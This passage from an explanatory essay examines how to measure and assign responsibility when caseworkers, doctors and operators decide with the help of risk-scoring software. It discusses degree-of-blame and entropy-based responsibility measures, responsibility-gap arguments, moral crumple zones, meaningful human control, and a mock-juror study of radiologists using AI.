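Calculating the degree of responsibility requires knowing all the votes. The caseworker may not have known them when voting, so Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame*, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the person believed before acting. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has live bullets, though none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

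Suppose our caseworker votes for removal, 80 percent sure that the result will be 3–0 and 20 percent sure that it will be 2–1. The degree of blame is:

0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

On this definition, caseworkers who expect everyone to agree with them have a lower degree of blame, even if they had no good reason to expect it. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what a person should have believed. Suppose the supervisor had emailed doubts about the case for removal, and anyone who read the email would have thought a 2–1 vote 80 percent likely. By that standard, a caseworker who didn't read it has a degree of blame of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.9.

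Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, describes an attempt to apply these definitions to a real child-protection case. Baby P died from continuous neglect and abuse that social services and an examining doctor had missed. Chockler and colleagues modelled what was known and unknown in the case and tried to quantify each party's blame. Such a model can help an inquiry by making its assumptions explicit. But someone still has to decide what the doctor and the social workers should have believed, and most of the dispute is likely to be about that.

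"Blame" is also a misleading word for this number. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had. Even if the removal saved the child's life, the caseworker's degree of blame for the removal is still 0.6. The number measures how much the caseworker could expect their vote to matter, and we need other reasons to decide whether they deserve criticism or thanks.

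### Predicting the person from the machine

Agencies also need to know how much their staff contribute over thousands of cases. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, argue that Chockler and Halpern's formula cannot tell them this, because it describes one known outcome and designers have to plan for many uncertain ones. Their own measure uses entropy, the same quantity that some developers use to express a classifier's uncertainty. Here it measures how hard it is to predict an action:

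Human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the entropy of the final action, Z, across all cases. H(Z|Y) is the entropy that remains once we know the machine's output, Y. The human share is 0 if we can predict the action exactly from the output, and 1 if knowing the output doesn't help us predict it at all.

Suppose the software flags half of all reports, and the caseworker follows it 90 percent of the time, departing equally often from flags and non-flags. The caseworker then investigates half of all reports, so H(Z) is 1. Once we know whether the software flagged a report, we can predict the decision with 90 percent accuracy, and the remaining entropy is:

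−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47

The caseworker's share is therefore 0.47. If the caseworker follows the software 99 percent of the time, the share drops to 0.08. The share is far larger than the override rate because even occasional overrides make decisions much harder to predict.

To find out what share a person should have, Douer and Meyer modelled an operator who uses a machine to tell targets from harmless objects. They describe each party's ability by its *sensitivity*, the number of standard deviations between the average readings for the two kinds of object. When errors are evenly balanced, a party with a sensitivity of 1 is right about 69 percent of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3 is right about 87 percent.

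The operator's share falls below 20 percent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive and their sensitivity is high, the operator's share is 40 to 60 percent. If they are equally poor, it is 60 to 80 percent, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change their mind.

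Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop can be futile, since a person with formal authority may have almost no effect on the outcome. This is a good argument against treating a signature as proof of human control. But this happens only when the machine is much better than the person, and many current tools are not very good. The American pretrial tools have AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73, which correspond to sensitivities of only about 0.5 to 0.9 under the model's assumptions. A judge no better than such a tool should still have a causal share of roughly 60 to 80 percent.

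The model's other assumptions limit what it can tell us about a hotline:

- The person and the machine perform equally well throughout the period. A caseworker who is still learning, or who gets tired by the afternoon, breaks this assumption.
- The person knows how reliable the machine is and uses that knowledge rationally. This is hard for staff who are unsure what went into the score.
- The person and the machine have uncorrelated information. A caseworker and a score that rely on the same file do not.
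- Time and effort don't matter. The model therefore gives an operator who must approve every action the same share as one who can only veto it, although a veto takes extra effort that a busy supervisor may want to avoid.

For most of their results, Douer and Meyer also assume the operator and the machine's designers agree on how bad each mistake is. If they disagree strongly, a rational operator relies less on the machine. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share rises from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent if the two parties' decision criteria differ by more than a factor of ten. If a caseworker thinks a missed case is 4 times as bad as a needless visit and the agency thinks it is 9 times as bad, they differ by a factor of only 2.25.

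### Measured and felt shares

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students played factory inspectors, judging whether items were defective or intact by the height of a rectangle on a screen. A red or green light showed a machine's verdict. Half of the students had an easy version of the task, which made them better at telling the items apart, and half had a hard one. Each student judged 100 items with a weak machine and 100 with a strong one.

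Douer and Meyer calculated each student's share from their choices. They also asked how far the students felt that they had relied on the machine and how much it had contributed, and turned the answers into a score for the student's own contribution:

| Student | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
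| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Most of the predictions were fairly close, but the share of weak students with a strong machine was almost four times the predicted one. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence. Together with the machine, these students had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so their larger share consisted partly of mistakes and they would have done better to copy the light.

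The students' sense of their own contribution rose and fell with their measured share, but statistical analysis suggested that this sense depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on what they had actually done. The questions were about reliance and contribution, so the answers do not show whether the students felt guilty or answerable for their mistakes.

In another experiment, 30 students did the hard version of the task with two strong machines of equal sensitivity. One machine used a threshold suited to the students' payoffs. The other almost never missed a defect but gave so many false alarms that only about half of the items it flagged were defective. The students' measured share was 43 percent with the first machine and 85 percent with the second. But the students and the second machine together had a sensitivity of about 1.0, the same as the students alone. Whoever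 chose the second machine's threshold had doubled the students' share and removed nearly all the benefit of a good machine.

Caseworkers override a badly set threshold because somebody else's choice has made the software less useful to them. A manager could easily overlook this and misread such a result, because the caseworkers are, in a sense, exercising more control.

### Zero responsibility for a tank of milk

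Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to an Israeli dairy with thirty milk tanks. When a sensor reports that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a tank is empty when it still contains milk.

About one alert in 3,900 is false. Operators relying on memory correctly judge whether a tank is empty about 90 percent of the time, so even when an operator thinks the tank is full, an alert that it is empty is right 99.8 percent of the time. Flushing a tank that still contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and leaving the control room to check an empty one costs 750. When the operator doubts the alert, flushing has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with 748 for checking. The best policy is therefore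 always to obey the alert. An operator who does so adds nothing to the machine's output, so their causal share is zero.

Douer and colleagues then described to five employees an incident in which an operator obeys a false alert during a busy shift and the dairy loses about 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the person in the story had little responsibility. The shift supervisor held that person fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave answers similar to the supervisor's. Douer and colleagues call these responses anecdotal and warn that managers may unjustly blame operators who were right to trust a machine.

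The zero is an average over all alerts, and this alert was unusual. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours, so anyone who knew this would have distrusted the alert. The supervisor in the interview correctly said that the operator could have called to check, but nothing in the story would have made the operator doubt this one alert among roughly 144 a day. The dairy, however, knew that its sensors failed every month. Operators seem to have relied on memory for when each tank was last filled, so displaying those times might have saved the milk.

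The model compares only the operator and the automation, leaving out the people who bought the sensors and designed the display. If the operator's share is zero, the automation's share is 100%.

### Measuring a single case

Inquiries usually concern one bad outcome, such as the child in hospital a month after the caseworker closed the nurse's report. The entropy measure does not apply to a single decision, because there is no pattern to predict. Douer and Meyer (2023) therefore propose two further measures in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*.

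One measure estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. It compares the probability supported by the machine's output alone, the probability supported by the person's own evidence alone, and the probability a rational person would reach from both. The closer the combined probability is to the one based on the person's evidence, the larger the person's share. The other measure estimates how reasonable the action was, given the combined probability. The best available action scores 1, and worse ones score less.

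In one example, a machine reports a danger, and its report alone implies a 72 percent probability that the danger is real. The person's own observation alone implies 1 percent. Together they imply 8 percent, so the person supplied 79 percent of the information. Ignoring the alarm was the best choice and scores 1 for reasonableness, even though the danger turned out to be real. An inquiry that judged the person only by the outcome would blame them for making the right decision, which would still end badly 8 percent of the time.

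Separating the decision from its outcome is an important improvement, but both measures have problems. For the family where the caseworker's worry and the score each implied a 31 percent risk, the caseworker supplied half of the information if the two are independent. But if the score only repeats what the caseworker saw, all three probabilities are 31 percent, and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

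The reasonableness score depends on the units in which we express costs. Suppose the risk is 16 percent and a missed case is 9 times as bad as a needless visit. If a needless visit costs 1 and a missed case 9, closing the report has an expected cost of 1.44 and investigating 0.84. The formula raises e to the power of the difference, 0.84 − 1.44, so closing scores e^(−0.6), or 0.55. If the costs are 10 and 90, the trade-off is the same, but the score falls to e^(−6), or 0.002. Two experts who differ only in their choice of units could therefore disagree about whether the caseworker's decision was fairly reasonable or indefensible. An inquiry could more safely report which action had the lower expected cost, and by how much.

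### Care and carelessness can look alike

A caseworker might read every file, reach an independent judgment and agree with the software 99 percent of the time. A colleague might never open a file, always intend to accept the recommendation and press the wrong button once in a hundred cases. If the software flags half of the reports, both have a share of 0.08. Chockler and Halpern's measure doesn't distinguish between them either, since it gives both 1/2 for a 3–0 vote.

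The entropy measure has this problem because it does not distinguish the machine's influence on the person from agreement between the two. Seeing the tool's recommendations raised the Dane County judge's agreement with them from 69.9 to 75.5 percent. If we assume for simplicity that the recommendations and disagreements were evenly balanced, the judge's measured share was 0.88 without the tool and 0.80 with it. But a judge who has never seen a recommendation has made the whole decision, so the first number should be 1. The drop of 0.08 is a better indication of the tool's influence than either number alone.

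Unpredictability is also a poor measure of judgment. A caseworker who decides by tossing a coin has a share of 1. One who always does the opposite of what the software recommends has a share of 0, because the software's output predicts every decision.

An agency can tell a careful caseworker from a careless one by looking at cases in which the software was wrong. If the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and the careful caseworker catches every error and otherwise agrees with it, their causal share rises to 0.29, while the careless colleague's stays at 0.08. A software fault that gave Allegheny County's screeners wrong scores accidentally provided this kind of evidence. An agency could also test its staff on old files with deliberately altered scores.

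### Adding the people who set the threshold

A measure can give a share only to the parties in its model. Halpern's example is a patient with lung cancer. If the model has no variable for smoking, it cannot show that smoking caused the cancer. Similarly, a model that includes only the votes of a caseworker, a score and a supervisor cannot show that the manager who set the threshold contributed to a removal.

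The manager is easy to add to Chockler and Halpern's model. Suppose the manager set the threshold at 15, the family's score was 16, and a threshold of 17 would have turned the software's vote against removal. After a 3–0 vote, the manager has a degree of 1/2, the same as the caseworker. If the software was in a 2–1 majority, the manager has a degree of 1. Including the manager does not lower the caseworker's degree in either case, so an inquiry can examine managers' responsibility without reducing that of caseworkers. The same is true for the developers who chose the outcome and the records.

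The entropy measure is harder to fix. It is based on how much each person makes outcomes vary from case to case, so a manager who keeps the threshold at 15 all year has a share of zero, even if we add them to the model. Their influence would appear only if we compared periods or offices with different thresholds, as Douer and Meyer did with their two strong machines. Such a measure will tend to leave out an organisation's standing decisions, which affect every family that comes through the hotline.

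### From a causal share to blame

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) point out that people can judge someone causally responsible for an outcome without blaming them for it. A marksman who clearly caused a death may still have acted reasonably if the victim would otherwise have endangered other people's lives.

A person can therefore have a high causal share without having done anything wrong, or a low share while being seriously at fault. The person in Douer and Meyer's example supplied most of the information and overrode the machine, and was right to do so on the evidence available. The caseworker who never opens a file has a low share because they neglected the task the agency gave them. That neglect doesn't excuse them, though they might have an excuse if the agency gave them only ninety seconds per report.

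A share of zero can still be a defence against a more specific accusation. If the supervisor always copied the software and the software favoured removal, the caseworker can say that a different vote would not have kept the child at home. This defends against the accusation of causing the removal, but not of voting for it without reading the file.

Agencies should be careful about attaching consequences to these numbers. If an agency blamed caseworkers in proportion to their share, a caseworker who followed the software 90 percent of the time could cut their blame from 0.47 to 0.08 by following it 99 percent of the time, even when they had good reason to override it. If a regulator instead required a minimum human share as proof of meaningful control, an agency could comply by buying worse software.

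The numbers are more useful for deciding what to change. If a caseworker who uses the software sensibly has a share near zero, more training or stricter discipline for caseworkers will prevent few injuries. The agency would do better to improve the model, reconsider the threshold or give caseworkers information that the software lacks.

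## Whether added judgments leave anyone morally responsible

The caseworker closed the nurse's report, and a month later the child was in hospital. An inquiry can use a causal share to measure how much the caseworker's decision mattered. The caseworker is to blame only if they also had enough control over the decision and knew enough about its possible consequences. The same conditions apply to the developer, the manager who set the threshold and everyone else who shaped the decision.

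### Who loses control or knowledge

Liedtke and Langanke (2026), in *Moral diversity and the challenge of responsibility in AI-CDSS*, which concerns decision support in hospitals, list four preconditions for responsibility. A person must act voluntarily, have enough information, be capable of governing their own actions and have an alternative. Each added judgment can weaken at least one of these for somebody:

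| Added judgment | Who is affected | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Caseworker | Knowledge of what the 16 leaves out |
| Score | Developer | Knowledge of the particular family |
| Ranking | Caseworker | Control over what happens to families too far down the list to reach |
| Confidence report | Caseworker | A reliable sense of their own certainty, if it drifts towards the software's |
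| Check | Caseworker | A free choice, if only one of the two options requires an explanation |

Most of these losses are partial, and some do not excuse the decision-maker. Ignorance is a good excuse only if the person could not reasonably have avoided it. A caseworker in Douglas County who never read the training materials has a weak excuse for not knowing what the score omits. A caseworker in New York has a strong excuse for not knowing that an algorithm flagged the case, because the agency never reveals it.

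### An argument about machines that act alone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, in an article about machines that learn. The argument has five steps:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen and prevented it.
2. A machine that learns will sometimes cause harm that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen or prevented.
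3. So no person is to blame for that harm.
4. The machine is not to blame either, because it is not a moral agent.
5. So nobody is to blame.

Matthias concluded that society must either do without learning machines or accept some harm for which nobody is responsible. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, explain that the argument depends on these machines both working with little or no supervision and adapting to their surroundings in ways that nobody fully determined. A mechanical loom works unsupervised but doesn't adapt, so when it injures someone in normal use, we can usually blame a person who should have predicted or prevented the injury.

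Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Such a weapon might kill people who have surrendered. The programmer may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, the officer who sent it did not choose these people as targets, and punishing a machine is pointless. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to answer for such deaths, and that armies therefore should not use these weapons.

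Some unpredictable machines are safer overall than the people they replace, so a rule against ever using them would lead to more deaths. This weakens the argument that whoever deployed the machine is responsible because they knew it was unpredictable and could have chosen not to use it.

### When a person signs

The hotline's software only calculates a number, and the caseworker could have sent an investigator whatever that number was. It therefore seems wrong to say that nobody could have prevented the harm.

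One version of the argument still holds, though. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* discusses a "deferential radiologist", who follows an opaque system when further thought cannot remove the uncertainty. In the earlier example, the software is right in 90 of 100 cases and the caseworker in 70. Suppose that this caseworker has no relevant information that the software lacks and defers to it, and the software turns out to be wrong. Nobody did anything wrong, since the developer had published the error rate, the agency had adopted the tool because it reduced injuries, and the caseworker could have prevented this injury only by following a policy that would leave more children injured.

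This is a bad outcome of a good decision, which was possible long before software. The harm was also foreseeable in one sense. If the threshold is 20 percent and the agency closes 1,000 reports scored at 16 percent risk, it can expect about 160 of those children to come to harm, though it cannot know which ones. Because the agency cannot claim to be surprised, it has to argue that the threshold was justified, and it can do so in public.

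Vallor and Vierkant doubt that control and knowledge are the real difficulty, because people deciding alone also lack full control and knowledge. Hunger, tiredness and unconscious bias can influence a choice, and people often invent reasons for it afterwards, though researchers still dispute how well some of these findings replicate. If every such lapse removed responsibility, nobody would have been responsible for the hotline's decisions before it started using the score. Vallor and Vierkant instead justify blame by its effects. They argue that people who have to answer to each other become more responsible over time.

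This works only if the people who answer for a decision are vulnerable to those they have harmed. A caseworker whose name is on the form may have to face the child's mother, while a developer whose contract ended two years ago will probably never hear of her. Vallor and Vierkant call this the *vulnerability gap*. It seems to describe the hotline better than Matthias's gap does, since the people whose choices affect thousands of families are the least vulnerable to those families.

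### Four gaps at one hotline

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people use one name for four different problems, which can also arise with software that doesn't learn. All four could arise from the nurse's report:

- *Culpability.* There is nobody whom others can fairly blame. The caseworker and the developer each relied on the other to take the nurse's call into account, and both had reasonable grounds.
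- *Moral accountability.* People cannot explain their decisions to one another. The mother asks why nobody came, and all the caseworker can tell her is that the score was 16.
- *Public accountability.* Officials cannot explain their decisions to a public body. The county board asks why the tool predicts removals and not injuries, and the only people who know work for a contractor.
- *Active responsibility.* People do not recognise a duty to prevent harm, or cannot fulfil it. Nobody checks whether children from closed reports turn up in hospital, because the developer thinks this is the agency's job and the agency has no analyst.

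A signature may give people someone to blame, but it does not help with the other three, which need attention even when nobody is at fault. The agency can teach caseworkers what the score means, require the contractor to explain its choices and hire an analyst.

### Reasons to worry less

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as follows. If we can trace responsibility to a person, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target either, it is a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible.

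That last step is not justified. Suppose nobody can answer for the threshold because the agency kept no record of who chose it. The mother's demand for an answer is still reasonable, and it is the agency's fault that she cannot get one. Tigard argues more persuasively that responsibility is flexible. We already hold people to account when their dogs bite unpredictably, and we can similarly demand that those who run a system do better next time.

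In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared autonomous machines to bridges. A bridge can collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if the builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has settled which precautions are reasonable for AI, and that leaving the question to engineers would let a profession judge itself. English courts once relied heavily on doctors' opinions to decide whether treatment was negligent, and they have moved away from this for much the same reason.

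Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges pessimists to specify when responsibility gaps arise and why they would be bad. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, answers that a gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about what "gap" means. If a gap exists only where somebody ought to be responsible, then every gap is a problem by definition, and the question becomes whether anyone ought to be responsible. When the caseworker was right to close the report, somebody still owes the mother an explanation, even though no one should be blamed.

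Danaher goes further and argues that we should welcome some responsibility gaps. In a *tragic choice*, every option sacrifices something the person had a duty to protect. Suppose the agency has one investigator left and two children in equal danger, so that whoever chooses must abandon one of them. People cope by denying that the choice was tragic, by delegating it, or by making it themselves and living with the guilt. Delegating it to other people moves the distress to them, as happened to the moderators who screen violent posts for social networks. A machine feels no distress, so delegating to it spares everyone that distress, provided we then stop looking for a person to blame. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

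Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even when making it oneself would not be, and that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice.

However, the argument fits added judgments poorly. The caseworker still signs, so they keep the guilt that delegation was supposed to remove. The choice between the two children was also tragic only because the budget left one investigator available. Even if we should spare the caseworker, we have no reason to spare whoever set that budget. Danaher discusses a related worry, *agency laundering*, in which people use a machine to hide their own part in an outcome.

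### Can the software take a share?

Another way to close the gap is to hold the machine responsible. The philosopher Christian List has suggested that some AI systems may resemble companies and other groups, which can bear responsibility of their own.

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, because a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility, and AI systems do none of these. Bellenguez and colleagues also deny that algorithms can be responsible, partly because they are not conscious. But many people hold companies responsible, even though a company is not conscious either, at least apart from its members.

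*Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* suggests a less demanding test, which requires that the target of our demands can understand them and respond appropriately. The hotline's score fails this test because a formula that turns records into a number cannot respond to anything a mother tells it. A conversational model might apologise and give reasons. Vallor and Vierkant point out that such models often invent explanations for their mistakes, but people do this too, so it cannot be what disqualifies the machine.

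A better reason is that blame affects a company through its members, who dislike being blamed and can change what the company does. If the agency blames its software, nothing improves until a person retrains or replaces it. Holding the software responsible would therefore add nothing to holding that person responsible. The comparison with companies better supports holding the agency responsible than holding its software responsible.

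As with causal shares, giving software a share of responsibility would not in itself reduce anyone else's, but an agency could use the software's share as an excuse. Liedtke and Langanke's term for clinical AI, a "third quasi-actor", avoids suggesting that the software provides such an excuse. The software influences what the doctor and patient decide, but it cannot be held accountable by either of them.

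### Many hands

Matthias's argument concerns harm that nobody could have prevented. In many real failures, several people could have prevented the harm, but each did slightly too little. Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this the *problem of many hands*. Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that it also affects software, which large teams build from parts that other people wrote.

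Suppose a well-run hotline wrongly closes 4 of every 100 reports like the nurse's. Five lapses each add one more: an unclear manual, a rushed training session, an outdated model, a supervisor who skips spot checks and a caseworker who skims the file. The hotline now wrongly closes 9 of every 100. More than half of these mistakes come from carelessness, but no single lapse accounts for more than one in nine. An inquiry that separately examines the five people behind the lapses will find five minor faults but no one to hold responsible for the mistakes.

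Kiener (2025) describes the problem with AI as "responsibility abundance", meaning that many people are responsible for the harm. This fits the five people at the hotline better than the idea of a responsibility gap does. But none of them is responsible for the total that led to the child's injury.

### The nearest human

In a third kind of case, people blame someone too readily. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the person damages their reputation but protects the system's, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

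Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car was driving itself when its sensing system failed. Prosecutors charged the operator, who should have been watching the road and could have braked. But Uber had chosen to test unsafe features on public roads, and Arizona had allowed the tests because it wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber and Arizona both deserve some of the blame. The operator may deserve some too, but a person can be at fault and still be given far more than their share of the blame.

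At the hotline, the caseworker would be a crumple zone if the agency allowed ninety seconds per report, never explained the score and then dismissed them for missing the danger. The same injury can therefore call for three different responses:

| Diagnosis | What happened | Who is at fault | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Everyone decided well, and the child was among the 16 percent | Nobody | An explanation and support for the family |
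| Many hands | Five people each made a small mistake | All five, and managers who never looked at the total | Clear duties for each person, and a review of the whole process |
| Moral crumple zone | The caseworker had no real chance to notice the danger | The managers who set the workload and training | More time and information for the caseworker, and consequences for the managers |

The wrong remedy can make things worse. If the agency tries to solve the problem of many hands by making one caseworker answer for every outcome, without giving the caseworker more control, the caseworker becomes a crumple zone, blamed for failures they could not prevent. If the agency treats the five lapses as a responsibility gap and only compensates the family, all five lapses will continue.

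### Doctors who answer for tools they did not choose

Patients and physicians can willingly accept this position. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews and focus groups in Belgium with 16 patients and 11 physicians about a planned AI tool to help decide who needs a biopsy. The patients wanted a doctor to be responsible. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. The physicians agreed that they would remain responsible, although they do not control how such tools work. One radiologist thought it would be better if developers took responsibility, and said that if doctors still had to supervise everything and answer for it, the software was "not worth the money".

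The interviewers asked patients whether the doctor, the developer or both should be responsible for an error. They did not offer the hospital as an option, although it would buy the tool and decide how many scans each radiologist reads. Patients might have named the hospital if it had been offered. Koshmanova and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have contributed to the focus on physicians.

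Doctors already answer for decisions based on laboratory tests, though few control the laboratory. This is fair as long as they know when a test is likely to mislead them and can order another. The Belgian radiologists were less sure that these conditions hold with AI. One complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know".

Omeljančiuk and colleagues propose five requirements for AI in medicine. Clinical judgment should come first, nobody should force clinicians to automate, people should be able to trace and understand the system's outputs, patients should know about its use, and clinicians should keep their authority. These requirements would protect a doctor who wants to overrule the software, but they may do less for one who agrees with it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors wrongly accept an AI's confirmation of their first impression in 5 to 30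 percent of decisions, and that explanations barely reduce this. Doctors who have full authority but only four minutes per patient will probably keep making these mistakes.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to address the four gaps through *meaningful human control*, an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. In their version, people and software together must meet two conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*.

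Tracking requires that the whole arrangement respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. One test is to change a reason and see whether the decision changes. If the nurse had reported a burn, the agency would have had a much stronger reason to send someone. The score would still have been 16, but the arrangement passes the test if the caseworker reacts to the burn. An agency could run this test with invented reports. If caseworkers close the report about the burn as often as the one about dirty clothes, the arrangement no longer responds to what callers say.

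Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can and cannot do, recognises their own responsibility for what it does, and is able to act on that responsibility. A hotline can fail this test even if the people involved together have all the necessary knowledge and control. The developer knows that the score omits the nurse's call but never sees the report, while the caseworker sees the report but doesn't know about the omission. A warning beside the score would give the caseworker both the knowledge and the control.

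Someone can be morally responsible even when the software is not transparent. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, a manager who knowingly adopts a system that nobody can explain is responsible for adopting it. But an explanation gives the caseworker no control if it arrives months after the injury and only specialists can follow it.

The conditions don't specify how much understanding is enough or whose reasons are relevant. A tool could perfectly track an agency's wish to avoid bad press and still send investigators to hundreds of families who don't need them. Someone has to decide how much the parents' reasons count before anyone can test for tracking.

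### Naming the owners in advance

In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) point out that employees who use decision support usually have no say in whether their employer adopts it. The employer expects them to decide faster, check recommendations they may only partly understand, and remain responsible for the results.

The organisation meets the conditions for responsibility better than any of these employees. It controls caseloads, training and the threshold, can require the developer to explain the model, and can see patterns across thousands of cases. The usual objection is that an organisation cannot feel guilt or be imprisoned. A fine on a child-protection agency comes out of public money and might leave it with fewer investigators. Vallor and Vierkant also doubt that a corporate fine would satisfy victims of grave harm if no individual is blamed. So before anything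 goes wrong, the organisation has to choose people who will answer on its behalf.

Adensamer and colleagues worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour on guidelines and a digital tool, Vera, that help organisations match responsibilities to roles when they introduce decision support. The tool also highlights conflicts of interest and what Adensamer and colleagues call "responsibility vacuums". One might arise, for example, if it were no one's job to check each year whether the score is still calibrated.

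At a hotline, at least three choices need an owner, who must have the power to change them:

| Choice | Possible owner | Power the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome that the score predicts | Director of the agency | To make the developer change it, or to withdraw the tool |
| The threshold | Deputy director | To move it, and to get enough investigators for the new level |
| The override rule | Head of the hotline | To give staff time for overrides and protect those who make reasonable ones |

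Each entry should follow Liedtke and Langanke's general scheme for responsibility by specifying who is responsible to the people affected and to an authority that can impose sanctions, for what, to what extent, over what period and under what standard. An entry for the threshold might read: "The deputy director is fully responsible to reported families and to the county board for the 20 percent threshold until the end of the year, under the agency's published view that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless visit." Parents who think that ratio is wrong would then know to take their objection to the deputy director.

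People disagree about whether someone can become responsible just by declaring that they are. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether certain people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI through a speech act. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes that people share the responsibility by taking it upon themselves. A declaration can plausibly create a duty to explain, apologise and put things right, but it cannot make somebody guilty of an injury they had no way to foresee.

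A declaration also has to be voluntary. If caseworkers must accept responsibility for the software's mistakes to keep their jobs, the agency is still using them as a crumple zone to absorb blame, and the declaration only puts that in writing. The declaration must also come from whoever controls the decision. If the deputy director cannot move the threshold because the county board fixes the number of investigators, the board should answer for the threshold.

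## How jurors and observers assign blame

An agency can record in advance who is responsible for its threshold, but after an injury other people decide whom to blame, with the case file in front of them. The file on the nurse's report contains the nurse's account and the caseworker's reasons for closing the report. The agency's software has added a score of 16, a "low confidence" label and a notice that the decision was unusual, and the child's lawyer can read all of these aloud. Much of the experimental evidence on how people react to such files comes from radiology.

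### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports a study that Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked members of the public to act as jurors in a malpractice suit. One group of 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed in a patient's brain, and another group of 682 about a radiologist who missed a lung cancer. Each participant read one of five versions of the story and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. These are the shares who said no, and so sided with the patient:

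| What the story said about the AI | Missed bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also found nothing, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It flagged the abnormality, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist makes the same mistake in every row. When the AI had caught the bleed, the share siding with the patient was 17 points higher than without AI. In a jury of twelve, that is roughly the difference between a first vote of 7–5 and 9–3. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share was only 6 points lower than without AI, which could be due to chance. The defence was therefore hurt much more when the AI caught the bleed than it was helped when the AI missed it, which Bernstein calls an "AI penalty" in Brown University's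 *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

### What an error rate tells a juror

Two of the versions disclosed an error rate. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged scans that are normal, or one minus the positive predictive value. The *false omission rate* is the share of cleared scans that are abnormal. If an AI flags 100 of 1,000 brain scans and 50 of those show no bleed, its false discovery rate is 50 percent. If 9 of the 900 scans it clears show a bleed, its false omission rate is 1 percent.

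Disclosing either rate helped the radiologist considerably in the bleed case. In the cancer case the shares fell by only 6 and 7 points, a drop that could be due to chance with about 136 people per version. Bernstein suggests that people think AI is "magic" and become more forgiving when they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the false discovery rate better than the false omission rate, since an AI that is wrong about 1 cleared scan in 100 still sounds close to magic. The false omission rate may have helped simply because the radiologist's conclusion looks reasonable if such a reliable AI also cleared the scan.

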